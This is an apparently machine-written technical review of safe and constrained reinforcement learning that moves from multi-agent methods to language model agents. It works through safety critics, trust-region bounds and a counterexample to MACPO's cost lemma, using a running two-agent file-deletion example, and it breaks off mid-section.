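# Safety critics and constrained-policy guarantees: from multi-agent reinforcement learning to language model agents

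## Constrained decision problems and language model agents

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of harm within a set limit. Researchers developed it mainly for robots and vehicles, where one bad movement can break a machine or injure a bystander, and later extended it to groups of agents acting at the same time. One of its standard tools is the safety critic, a neural network that predicts how much harm will follow from an action. Developers now use closely related methods to train language models that write code, call tools and run commands. Researchers do not yet know whether the safety guarantees they proved for constrained reinforcement learning also hold for these language models.

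### Policies, costs and critics

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that records how well the step went. A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour: for every state it gives a probability π(a | s) to each available action. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

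J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ],

where E is the average over many episodes (complete runs of the task) and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The consequences of an action may come long after it, so training needs a way to judge individual actions. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive if the action does better than the policy's average in that state and negative if it does worse. Calculating these functions exactly is infeasible in large tasks, so researchers usually train a second network, the critic, to estimate them from experience while the policy learns.

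*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) adds a set of cost functions to the decision problem. A cost is a number that records unsafe events, and its budget d is the highest expected cost a policy may incur. Each cost has its own value, action-value and advantage functions, defined by replacing the reward R with the cost C. A safety critic is a critic for one of these costs. If an agent's policy leads to an average of 0.02 violations from the current state onwards, and one command would raise that to 0.30, the command has a cost advantage of 0.28, and training should make it less frequent.

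### The constrained objective

With these pieces the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, takes one line:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost, discounted in the same way as the return. A policy that meets every budget is feasible. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and explain its appeal over the obvious alternative, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. A penalty weight needs tuning, and no particular weight guarantees that the policy stays safe. A budget is in units that a person can choose directly. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, for instance, J_C is in essence the probability of failure.

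The limit applies to the average total cost of an episode, but stricter forms exist. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also describes constraints that require an episode's total cost to stay below a bound with at least a stated probability, and constraints on the cost of each step. Most methods still use the expected total, for which the theory is most developed.

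Suppose an agent can free disk space in two ways. A sweeping delete command completes the task in 80% of episodes but destroys something valuable in 10% of them, while deleting file by file completes it in 60% and destroys nothing. With a budget of 0.05, the best feasible policy picks each method half the time, which completes the task in 70% of episodes and destroys something valuable in 5%, exactly the budget. Under this objective, the budget is an allowance, and the optimal policy uses all of it when more violations would raise the success rate.

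The common way to find such a policy is with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that training adjusts as it goes. The policy learns to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d), while λ follows the rule

λ ← λ + η(J_C − d), never falling below zero,

with η a small step size. The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. In the disk example the price that matters is 2, because there the sweeping command scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, the same as the careful method; any lower price favours the sweep and any higher one favours care. Under mild conditions the right price recovers the constrained optimum, though at a tie like this one the optimum is a mixture that the price alone does not pick out. Nor does the method promise anything about the policies along the way. While λ is still climbing,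 the agent can overspend.

For several agents the corresponding problem is the constrained Markov game. In the version that Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, use for their algorithm MACPO, all the agents observe the same state, each draws an action from its own policy, and the environment responds to the joint action. They share one reward, but each agent i has its own cost functions, numbered j, and its own budgets:

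maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C,ij(π) ≤ d_ij for every agent i and every cost j,

where π is now the joint policy, the product of the individual ones. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a suite of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, adopts the same formulation. An agent's immediate cost depends here on the state and on its own action only. The others affect it through the next state: a car that runs a red light may hit nobody, yet the traffic it causes can lead to a collision further on. Other versions let a cost depend on the whole joint action, which suits collisions better, and drop the shared reward so that the agents may compete.

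### Small steps and shared training

The advantages that guide an update come from episodes that the old policy produced. They are a fair guide to policies close to it and a poor one to policies far away, which visit states that the old policy rarely reached. A trust region is a limit on how far one update may move the policy. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another,

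KL(π_old, π_new) = Σ π_old(a | s) ln( π_old(a | s) / π_new(a | s) ),

summed over actions and expressed in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Shifting a choice between two actions from 50:50 to 60:40 costs about 0.02 nats. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proved that expected return never falls if each update maximises an estimate of improvement minus a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state. The algorithm that people actually run, TRPO, swaps the penalty for a cap on the average divergence, because the provable step is usually too small to be useful. Achiam and colleagues put cost limits inside the same region. The bound remains in use for language models too: *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) takes a version of it as the starting point for comparing their training algorithms.

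Having several agents adds a difficulty because each must act only on its own observations. A single controller for the whole team would avoid this, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024), the most common compromise is to let the agents use shared information during training but only their own observations during execution. The shared information typically goes to the critics, which may take every agent's observations and actions as input. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes that this is legitimate because the critics are not used during execution. A shared safety critic can learn that two actions that look harmless separately are dangerous together, but after training, what it learned affects the agents' behavior only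 to the extent that it has changed their policies.

### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it, so it is already a policy. It becomes an agent when software carries out what it writes and feeds back the result. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the action at each turn might be a block of code and the observation its execution output, and the episode ends when the agent declares the task complete or reaches the turn limit. The state before a turn is the history so far: the instruction, the agent's earlier outputs and the environment's replies. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that this history is only a partial view of the true state. For example, a model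 that runs commands on a computer sees their output but not most of what is on the disk.

There are two ways to say what counts as one action. *SeeUPO* (2026) calls them token-level and sequence-level. At the token level every token is an action and the state is all the text up to that point. At the sequence level the action is a whole turn, one complete message or tool call, and the next state arrives with the environment's reply. One formula links them:

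π(turn | history) = Π π(token_i | history, earlier tokens of the turn),

so a single network yields both probabilities. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the two descriptions give the same return when rewards and stopping rules match and γ = 1, although a proof of safety may still depend on which of them it adopts.

The environment acts only on complete commands, so *A Practitioner's Guide* assigns the reward for a turn to its final token and zero to all the others. A cost for running a harmful command would naturally go on the same token. But the tokens that determine whether the command is harmful come earlier, and there may be very few of them, perhaps one directory name in a file path. Much of the turn may also be outside the command, since in the agents that *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes, each response contains reasoning as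 well as the action sent to the environment.

Two algorithms dominate the fine-tuning of such models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, PPO, as a simpler relative of TRPO. PPO divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and clips the ratio, commonly at 0.8 and 1.2. If the old policy gave a good token a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in that update does not improve the objective any further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best variant with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and a version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. Clipping only approximates a trust region, because it removes the incentive to move the policy further but sets no hard limit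 on the KL divergence.

PPO normally uses a critic to estimate advantages, and multi-turn text makes this harder. *Turn-PPO* (2025) observes that within a response each new state adds a single token to the previous one, while between responses a whole block of outside text is added at once, and that this irregularity adds noise to the critic's training.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does away with the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their scores as the baseline. The advantage of output i, in the notation of *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025), is

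A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In GRPO, four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The method is attractive largely for practical reasons. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic GRPO drops is typically as large as the policy. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty for distance from a separate reference model. The penalty therefore restrains drift over the whole of training, whereas a trust region limits each policy update.

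### Two agents and a workspace

In the example used to compare the arguments, two language model agents work on a software task. The coder writes code, and the runner executes commands. An episode lasts 20 turns of 500 tokens each, 10,000 tokens in all, and both agents receive a reward of 1 if the finished program passes its tests. Each command that deletes a file outside the workspace, the directory set aside for the task, incurs a cost of 1. The budget is 0.05 expected violations per episode, without discounting.

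That allows one violation in 20 episodes, or one in every 200,000 tokens, so a critic would have very few bad outcomes to learn from. Assigning responsibility is also difficult. Suppose the coder writes a clean-up script with a wrong path and, several turns later, the runner executes it, deleting a file. In the game of Gu, Kuba and colleagues, the runner incurs the cost because its action deleted the file. The coder's mistake reached the runner through the state, and the coder incurs no cost unless the designers give it its own cost function.

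A constrained objective, a critic and a proof might each transfer from robots to language model agents. The objective applies to any policy whose violations can be counted, whether its actions are motor torques or text. The critic is a predictor, so its usefulness depends on how well it can distinguish dangerous text from harmless text. The proof is harder to transfer because its conclusion holds only where its assumptions about the policies, the advantages and the size of each update also hold. Success with one of the three is no evidence that the others will transfer. For example, a team could train its agents with a limit on violations and see violations fall, but still have no guarantee for the next update.

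Researchers disagree about how to make such agents safe. Some argue that constrained training carries over, so that adding a cost signal and a budget to existing fine-tuning methods can keep language model agents acceptably safe. Others argue that training alone cannot secure actions as varied as text, and that a run-time filter outside the policy must check each proposed action and replace it if it is likely to lead to harm. A third group argues that the guarantee should come from an adversarial game, in which one player searches for ways to cause a violation and the agents learn to withstand the worst it can find.

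## How a safety critic discourages unsafe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions do damage. According to OpenAI's *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), developers usually avoid this problem by training in simulation, but more training is likely to move into the real world because human behaviour, among other things, is hard to simulate. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

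A Lagrange multiplier alone gives only coarse control over unsafe exploration, because it reacts only after violations and is a single number for the whole policy. A safety critic estimates the chance of failure for each state and action, so an update can make dangerous actions rarer without discouraging harmless ones. But the critic needs failures to learn from. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) accept that an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal must fail a few times, and they aim for a low failure rate instead of zero.

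### Conservative Safety Critics

The algorithm uses a cost signal from the environment, which is 1 when something catastrophic has happened, such as a walking robot falling over, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so the expected cost is the probability of failure. The budget d was 0.03 in the main experiments.

The critic Q_C(s, a) estimates the probability of failure for each state and action. It learns by comparing its estimate with a target that uses its own estimate for the next step. This is the Bellman update, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, write for failure probabilities as

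target = c + (1 − c) γ Q_C(s′, a′),

where c is 1 if s is a failure state, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. With γ = 0.99, an action that always leads straight to a fall has a target of 0.99, and an action that leads to a fall half the time has a target of about 0.50. Repeated updates carry the warning backwards, so that the critic eventually assigns a risk to actions several steps before the fall.

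Bharadhwaj and colleagues then make the critic overestimate on purpose. To the usual squared error they add the term

α × (average Q_C over recorded actions − average Q_C over the current policy's actions).

Minimising this term lowers the estimated risk of actions in the recorded data and raises it for actions that the current policy would choose. The two effects cancel for actions that are equally common in both, but the estimated risk rises if the policy has started to favour an action that the data rarely contain. The term comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, where it has the opposite sign because that method aims to underestimate reward. The weight α was 0.5, and values ten times smaller or larger gave nearly the same performance.

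The policy update counts this cautious estimate against the reward. It looks for a policy that maximises the average of

A_R(s, a) − (λ / (1 − γ)) Â_C(s, a),

where A_R is the reward advantage, Â_C is the overestimated cost advantage and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. A trust region keeps the average KL divergence of each update within 0.01 nats.

Suppose the runner in the workspace example has one command left, to clear out old build files. A sweeping delete has an expected reward of 0.90 and a 0.30 probability of destroying a file outside the workspace. A targeted delete has an expected reward of 0.70 and a probability of 0.02. The policy currently picks each half the time, so its average reward is 0.80 and its average cost is 0.16. The reward advantage is +0.10 for the sweeping delete and −0.10 for the targeted delete, so training on reward alone would favour the sweeping delete. The cost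 advantages are +0.14 and −0.14, respectively. If the total weight on cost is 2, the combined advantage is 0.10 − 2 × 0.14 = −0.18 for the sweeping delete and +0.18 for the targeted delete.

A limit of 0.01 nats allows the policy to move from 50:50 to about 57:43 in favour of the targeted command. That lowers the probability of failure in this state from 0.16 to 0.14, whereas a reward-only update of the same size would have raised it to 0.18. Any weight above 0.71 favours the targeted command. One update changes little, however. To lower the probability of failure to 0.05, the policy would have to choose the sweep at most about 11% of the time.

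For this reason Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use the critic while the agent is collecting data. The algorithm draws an action from the policy and executes it only if Q_C(s, a) is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(d − failure rate in the previous round).

If the estimated risk of a drawn action is above the threshold ε, the agent draws again, up to 100 times, and if no draw passes, it executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is very strict. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, ε is 0.0002. When the recent failure rate is above the budget, ε is negative, so no draw can pass and the agent takes the least risky of its 100 draws.

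### A bound on failures during training

The main theorem concerns every policy that training produces along the way, so it is a per-iteration guarantee, though one that holds with high probability and not with certainty. With probability at least 1 − ω, the failure probability of the updated policy is at most

d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate, and it shrinks with more samples. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting states that the old one seldom reached. It grows with the trust-region size δ and with ε_C, the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. If the critic overestimates by enough to cancel ζ and the last term, the failure probability stays within the budget.

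The proof assumes that every executed action passes the risk threshold, but an agent that reaches the limit of 100 draws acts even if none of them passed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They keep the limit because without it, a critic that rejected every action would stop the agent from acting.

The bound can be loose at the published settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, its last term equals about 1,400 × ε_C. The proof uses a worst-case value of 2 for ε_C, which makes the term about 2,800, far above the maximum probability of 1. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate the cost advantage by more than 28, but the algorithm caps Q_C at 1. The bound is tighter if the new policy's risk is close to the old policy's in every state. With ε_C = 0.01, for example, an overestimate of 0.14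 would cancel the term. But ε_C depends on the new policy, so developers cannot calculate it exactly before the update. The theorem explains why small updates and a cautious critic should help, but at these settings it does not give developers a failure rate they could rely on.

The experimental results are better than the bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: steering a point or a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it or pushing it out of bounds, and making a four-legged robot walk. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. Constrained Policy Optimization also got close to zero failures, but later in training. Even with the budget set to 0, there were quite a few failures at first, and the average fell below the chosen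 budget only after about 500 episodes. In the walking task, every method also started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

### Learning from failures elsewhere

Two other designs from 2020 try to move the early failures to a place where they do less harm. Srinivasan and colleagues divide training into two phases. The agent first practises in an environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot, and learns both a policy and a safety critic. It then learns the real task while the critic restricts what it may do. The restriction is a mask, which sets the probability of any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold to zero and rescales the rest:

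π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Srinivasan and colleagues also worried that the critic could be too pessimistic. If its training data come from every policy the agent has ever used, including the random ones at the start, a careful step can look dangerous because reckless steps followed it. So they train the critic on episodes in which the mask was already active. A careful step is then followed by more careful steps, and its estimated risk stays low. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately make their critic pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues found that their method had substantially fewer accidents than standard methods and learned faster in simulations of navigation, four-legged walking and handling an object with a robot hand.

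Thananjeyan and colleagues begin with a set of recorded violations, which a person can stage under supervision. The recordings don't have to show the task succeeding. The algorithm uses them to train a critic that estimates risk and a recovery policy trained only to reduce that estimate. A separate task policy is trained to maximize the reward. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and if the estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

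This creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall, the recovery policy steers away, and the agent ends up in open space. The task policy receives no signal that its proposal was not carried out. Thananjeyan and colleagues solve this by recording the proposed action together with the actual outcome. In effect, the task policy learns as if driving at a wall led to a detour, and it stops proposing that action if the detour wastes time. It therefore learns to act safely only with the recovery policy in place. Across six simulated tasks, the method traded violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best earlier method, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. The protection depends on the critic being right and on the recovery policy actually lowering the risk.

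### How a critic can act on a policy

These designs differ in whether they still use the critic after training. A multiplier penalty changes only the policy, so nothing intervenes if the policy makes a bad choice after training. Rejecting actions, or handing control to a recovery policy, keeps the critic in use at run time. In the clean-up example, a mask with a risk limit of 0.05 removes the sweeping delete and leaves only the targeted one, whatever the multiplier. A recovery policy might instead replace the sweeping delete with a harmless command that lists the files. Both methods depend on the critic's accuracy, and rejection also needs the policy to offer at least one acceptable alternative.

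Another option is to scale the reward. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) trains a critic to estimate the probability that an episode stays safe and multiplies each reward by it. In the clean-up example, the sweep would be worth 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 and the targeted command 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.69, so the agent would prefer the safer action without needing a Lagrange multiplier. The critic can initially treat every state as unsafe, so that rewards count for little until experience shows that the agent can earn them safely. An episode is safe here if its cumulative cost stays below a limit, so *SCPO* also adds the cost so far to the state, which lets the agent behave differently once it has reached the limit.

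Scaling rewards by the probability of safety has two drawbacks. Rewards must not be negative, because multiplying a reward of −10 by 0.1 would make a dangerous action look better. A risky action with a large enough reward can also still rank above a safe one. Mhamed and Gu give an example in which one action breaks the limit half the time and another never does. The advantages they report correspond to rewards of 200 and 20, which become 100 and 20 after scaling. They solve this by raising the safety probability to a power k before multiplying. Once k reaches 4, the risky action's scaled reward is at most 12.5, below the safe action's 20. As k goes to infinity, only actions that are certain to be safe keep any of their reward.

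### When the danger comes from a combination

With several agents, the risk of an action may depend on what the others are doing. Suppose the coder moves the only copy of a results file into a temporary directory, and the runner then empties that directory. Each action is harmless without the other. If the coder uses the directory this way in 2% of episodes, a critic that receives only the runner's observations and actions will estimate the risk of emptying it at 0.02. If the coder does so in 50% of episodes after further training, the true risk rises to 0.50, even though the runner's behavior hasn't changed. The critic's estimate will stay too low until more files are lost and it is trained on those losses.

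A centralised cost critic also receives information from the coder's side during training, so it can learn an estimate close to 1 for a directory that contains the results file and close to 0 for one that doesn't. Those estimates remain correct when the coder's behaviour changes. But the runner still acts on its own observations, which may not show whether the directory contains the file.

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) deals with this by letting the agents exchange messages while they act. Each agent has a hazard predictor, a small classifier that uses the agent's own observation to estimate the probability that its cost will exceed a set level within the next few steps. When this probability passes a threshold, the agent writes a message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned vector for its intention, a number for how far it intends to yield,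 and the hazard probability. Before acting, every agent reads up to three messages, chosen by how similar the sender's state is to its own. The threshold adjusts automatically so that agents write about 5% of the time. The rest of the method is standard. Centralised critics estimate reward and cost, a multiplier combines the two advantages, and the policy update uses PPO's clipping. A single budget applies to the cost averaged over the team.

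Patel and Truong ran Co2PO on seven simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Four were velocity tasks, in which agents must maintain a target speed even though their movements disturb one another. Their main measure was feasible return, the best return at any checkpoint whose average cost was within budget. On the velocity tasks, Co2PO averaged 1,709, compared with 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent version of PPO with a multiplier, and 738 for MACPO.

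Although Co2PO's messages are meant to prevent violations, its higher return came with many more of them during training than MAPPO-Lagrangian had. Patel and Truong's summary gives an average peak cost of 231 for Co2PO and 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Their Co2PO figures for the separate tasks are lower, between 126 and 154, but still at least five times the budget. MAPPO-Lagrangian was within budget after 16,000 steps on every velocity task, while Co2PO needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million. Between 29% and 45% of Co2PO's evaluation episodes went over budget, and none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Patel and Truong say that Co2PO deliberately accepts early violations in order to learn faster, and that some real systems could not tolerate them.

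The comparison does not isolate the effect of the messages either. Co2PO started with a multiplier of 0.1 and MAPPO-Lagrangian with 0.78, and Co2PO's policy had a learning rate more than five times as high. A weaker initial penalty could by itself produce both the early violations and the faster gains. Removing parts of Co2PO while keeping the other settings fixed gives better evidence. Without the blackboard, feasible return fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one velocity task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on another. Having agents write at every step also lowered it, to 1,915 and 1,284. When the hazard predictor was not trained, return on the second task fell to 566 and the final cost rose from 11.3 to 28.2, above the budget.

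On two of the three navigation tasks, no method met the budget. On the first of these, Co2PO finished with an average cost of 79 and MAPPO-Lagrangian with 56. The hazard labels also require a cost at every step, which is much more information than the occasional failure signal that Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume.

### Sparse costs and flat gradients

Safety critics work worst where failures are rare. If the two workspace agents are exactly on their budget, one turn in 400 contains a violation, and about 85% of random batches of 64 turns contain none. In most updates, the critic therefore trains only on safe turns. Deliberately overestimating risk protects against this, but it can also shrink the differences in estimated risk that the policy learns from. Suppose the critic in the clean-up example puts the risk of the sweeping delete at 1.00 and that of the targeted one at 0.95. Both estimates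 are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.28 to 0.05. With the same weight of 2 on cost, the sweep now scores 0.10 − 2 × 0.025 = +0.05, and the update makes the dangerous command more frequent.

Excessive caution can also stop an agent from exploring. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a grid-shaped island without stepping into the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. After some early accidents, the agent assigned low values to every cell and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to its input, it explored widely and learned to reach the goal. The experiment had no separate critic and included the penalty in the reward, so it illustrates the effect of early failures in general. Mani and colleagues argue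 that a single risk number provides too little information, so they train a network to predict how many steps away the nearest failure is likely to be.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, keep the single-number estimate but change where the overestimate applies. They describe critics as fragile when costs are sparse or noisy, and they argue that raising estimates everywhere weakens the signal the policy receives. Their Uncertain Safety Critic calculates for each recorded action how much a small change to that sample would alter the critic's parameters. A large value means the critic has seen little comparable data. The overestimate grows with the logarithm of this value and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average, so the critic is most cautious about unfamiliar actions that appear costly. After each update, the method also trains the critic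 on artificial costs for the most uncertain samples, interpolated from the nearest samples with confident predictions.

On a simulated driving task, Bethell and colleagues compared the slope of each critic's cost estimates with the true slope. The mean squared error was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for a plain critic and 1.95 for a conservative one, which supports their diagnosis. The conservative critic was the best at separating safe from unsafe areas overall, with a contrast error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new one. However, it blurred the boundary between those areas, and the policy needs a clear boundary to move in the right direction.

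The gains in actual safety are smaller. Bethell and colleagues report almost 40% fewer violations, but that is relative to an agent with no safety constraint. The figure comes from the CarButton1 task, where the new critic had an average cost of 6.01 and the conservative critic 5.57, both over the limit of 5. The new critic's reward was higher, at 6.38 against 5.48. Its average cost was within the limit on only two of the six tasks. Results also varied widely between runs, so many of the differences in cost may be noise. All six were single-agent tasks with continuous movements. Such movements suit the remedy, because interpolating costs makes sense only if similar actions have similar consequences. That is a fair assumption for steering angles but a poor one for shell commands, where a single character in a path can change which files are deleted.

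## What the multi-agent guarantees say and what they assume

A safety critic estimates how dangerous each action is. A guarantee bounds how far the policy's expected cost can rise when an update relies on such estimates. The standard method is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017). Each update searches a trust region for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. Because the estimates come from the old policy's episodes, the new policy can still exceed the limit, by at most the last term of the bound for Conservative Safety Critics. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) accordingly describes CPO's guarantee as "near constraint satisfaction".

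Gu and colleagues developed MACPO, which extends CPO to teams of agents, and claimed a stronger result. In their theorem, every policy that training produces meets every budget, and the team's expected reward never falls.

### Dividing an advantage among agents

When several agents update at once, changes that would each help alone can cancel out. Suppose the tests in the workspace fail because one setting is off, and the coder and the runner can each toggle it but currently don't. Toggling has an advantage of +1 for either agent, because the tests would then pass. If both learn to toggle it, the setting ends up off again and the tests still fail.

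MACPO avoids this by updating the agents one after another. It relies on an identity from earlier work by Kuba and others, which splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Each term is what one agent's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the actions of those after it. In the example, the coder's toggle contributes +1. Given that toggle, the runner's toggle contributes −1, so the joint advantage is 0 and the runner learns to leave the setting alone. The identity holds for any reward function and any order of agents.

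Each agent in turn maximises the average of its own term minus a penalty on its KL divergence. An agent can always keep its old policy, which scores zero, so its best score is never negative. The scores add up to a lower bound on the team's improvement, so the reward cannot fall.

### The cost bound

For costs, Gu and colleagues use a simpler quantity. The surrogate cost L_i is the average cost advantage of agent i's own actions under its new policy, taken over the states that the old policies visit and the actions that the other agents' old policies would choose. In the clean-up example, moving the runner from 50:50 to 57:43 in favour of the targeted delete gives a surrogate cost of about −0.02, which matches the fall in failure probability from 0.16 to 0.14.

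Lemma 4.3 of the paper turns this estimate into a limit. With one cost per agent, it reads

J_i(new) ≤ J_i(old) + L_i + ν_i × (sum over all agents h of KLmax_h),

where KLmax_h is the largest KL divergence between agent h's old and new policies in any state, and

ν_i = 4γ max|A_i| / (1 − γ)².

The last term is a safety margin. It allows for the new policies leading the team into states that the old ones seldom visited.

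At common settings, such as γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient is 39,600. If three agents each move by 0.000001 nats, the margin is 0.12, more than twice the workspace budget of 0.05. A move of that size changes a 50:50 choice to about 50.07:49.93, so reaching 57:43 would take about 100 updates. Making the same change in one update would need a margin of several hundred.

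The margin does not accumulate, because each update starts from the team's actual expected cost. But it limits every update to a tiny step.

### Taking turns within a shared allowance

Algorithm 1, the procedure that the theorem covers, updates agents one at a time, in a random order drawn each round. Before each agent's turn, the algorithm calculates how far that agent's policy may move without using up any other agent's slack, the gap between expected cost and budget. The agent then maximises its reward score within that distance while keeping the upper bound on its own cost within budget, given the moves already made that round.

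If three agents are each 0.12 below budget and the coefficient is 39,600, the first may move by at most about 0.000003 nats. If it moves that far, the other two cannot move in that round.

Under Theorem 4.4, expected reward never falls from one joint policy to the next, and every joint policy meets every budget. The theorem does not guarantee that the team ends up with a good policy. If two agents are exactly on their budgets, the formula gives every agent a radius of zero and learning stops, which still satisfies the theorem. This case matters because the best feasible policy often uses its whole budget, as in the disk example. Li and Azizan also point out that the proof does not guarantee convergence.

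### A gap in the lemma

The cost half of the theorem has a more serious problem, because Lemma 4.3 is false as the 2021 paper states it. The proof applies the TRPO bound to the joint policy. That bound needs the cost advantage of the joint action, but the proof uses the advantage of agent i's own action, which leaves out the effect of changes in the other agents' policies.

The workspace gives a counterexample. Suppose the coder writes a script that contains a wrong path with probability 0.02, and the runner's only possible action is to run it. Running a bad script costs the runner 1. With γ = 0.99, the runner's expected cost is 0.0198, within its budget of 0.05. Because the runner has no choice, the cost advantage of its own action is zero in every state. The surrogate and the coefficient are therefore zero too, and the lemma implies that the runner's cost cannot rise whatever the coder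 does. But if an update raises the coder's error rate to 0.10, the runner's expected cost rises to 0.099.

The cost in this example depends only on the state and the runner's own action, as the paper requires. The theorem's guarantee about budgets depends on the lemma, so it fails here too. Its guarantee about reward uses joint advantages and still holds for any update that starts from a feasible policy.

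Using the joint-action advantage in both the surrogate and the coefficient fixes the inequality, but agents can then no longer consider only their own costs. The coder's update would need a limit on how much it raises the runner's expected deletions. Algorithm 1 limits this only through the radius, which it calculates with the faulty coefficient.

### A checklist of assumptions

Even with the repair, the theorem depends on conditions that any new application has to meet.

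1. The algorithm knows the exact reward and cost advantages for every state and action. A critic's estimates contain errors that the bound does not include.
2. The KL limit applies to the largest change in any state, including states that the team almost never visits. With open-ended text, nobody could list those states.
3. The starting policy is feasible. A comment in the paper's pseudocode says that unsafe starting policies are allowed, but it refers to the experiments. In the proof, the allowed radius is sure to be non-negative only if the current policy meets its budgets.
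4. The agents act independently, given a state that they all observe. This makes the joint KL divergence in a state equal to the sum of the agents' own.
5. Each agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and on that agent's action.
6. The agents share one reward. If they had different ones, an update that helped one agent could hurt another.
7. The cost function is known. If a learned model supplies the costs, the theorem limits the model's scores, which may differ from the actual harm.
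8. Later costs count for less, with γ below 1. At γ = 1 the coefficient is infinite. At γ = 0.95 it falls to 1,520, but a deletion on the last of 20 turns then counts as only 0.38 of a violation.

The workspace budget has no discounting, so the theorem does not cover it as it stands.

Assuming a separate cost for each agent is restrictive even for robots. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, observe that constrained multi-agent methods generally make this assumption, although many constraints apply to a whole team. In their example, three robots carry a large payload towards an obstacle, and one should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, they get stuck.

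The method calculates how strongly each robot's action affects the closest approach to a violation and divides the cost in proportion. If the influences are 3, 1 and 0 and the team's cost is 1, the robots receive costs of 2.25, 0.75 and 0, which average 1. In the transport task, the method achieved 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes as constrained baselines. However, the calculation needs a differentiable model of how actions change the environment, and the method trains with a multiplier, so MACPO's theorem does not apply to it.

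### What the practical algorithms leave out

Like TRPO, the version of MACPO that Gu and colleagues actually run limits the average KL divergence instead of the largest one. It also drops the safety margin, so the cost constraint becomes

J_i(old) + L_i ≤ d_i.

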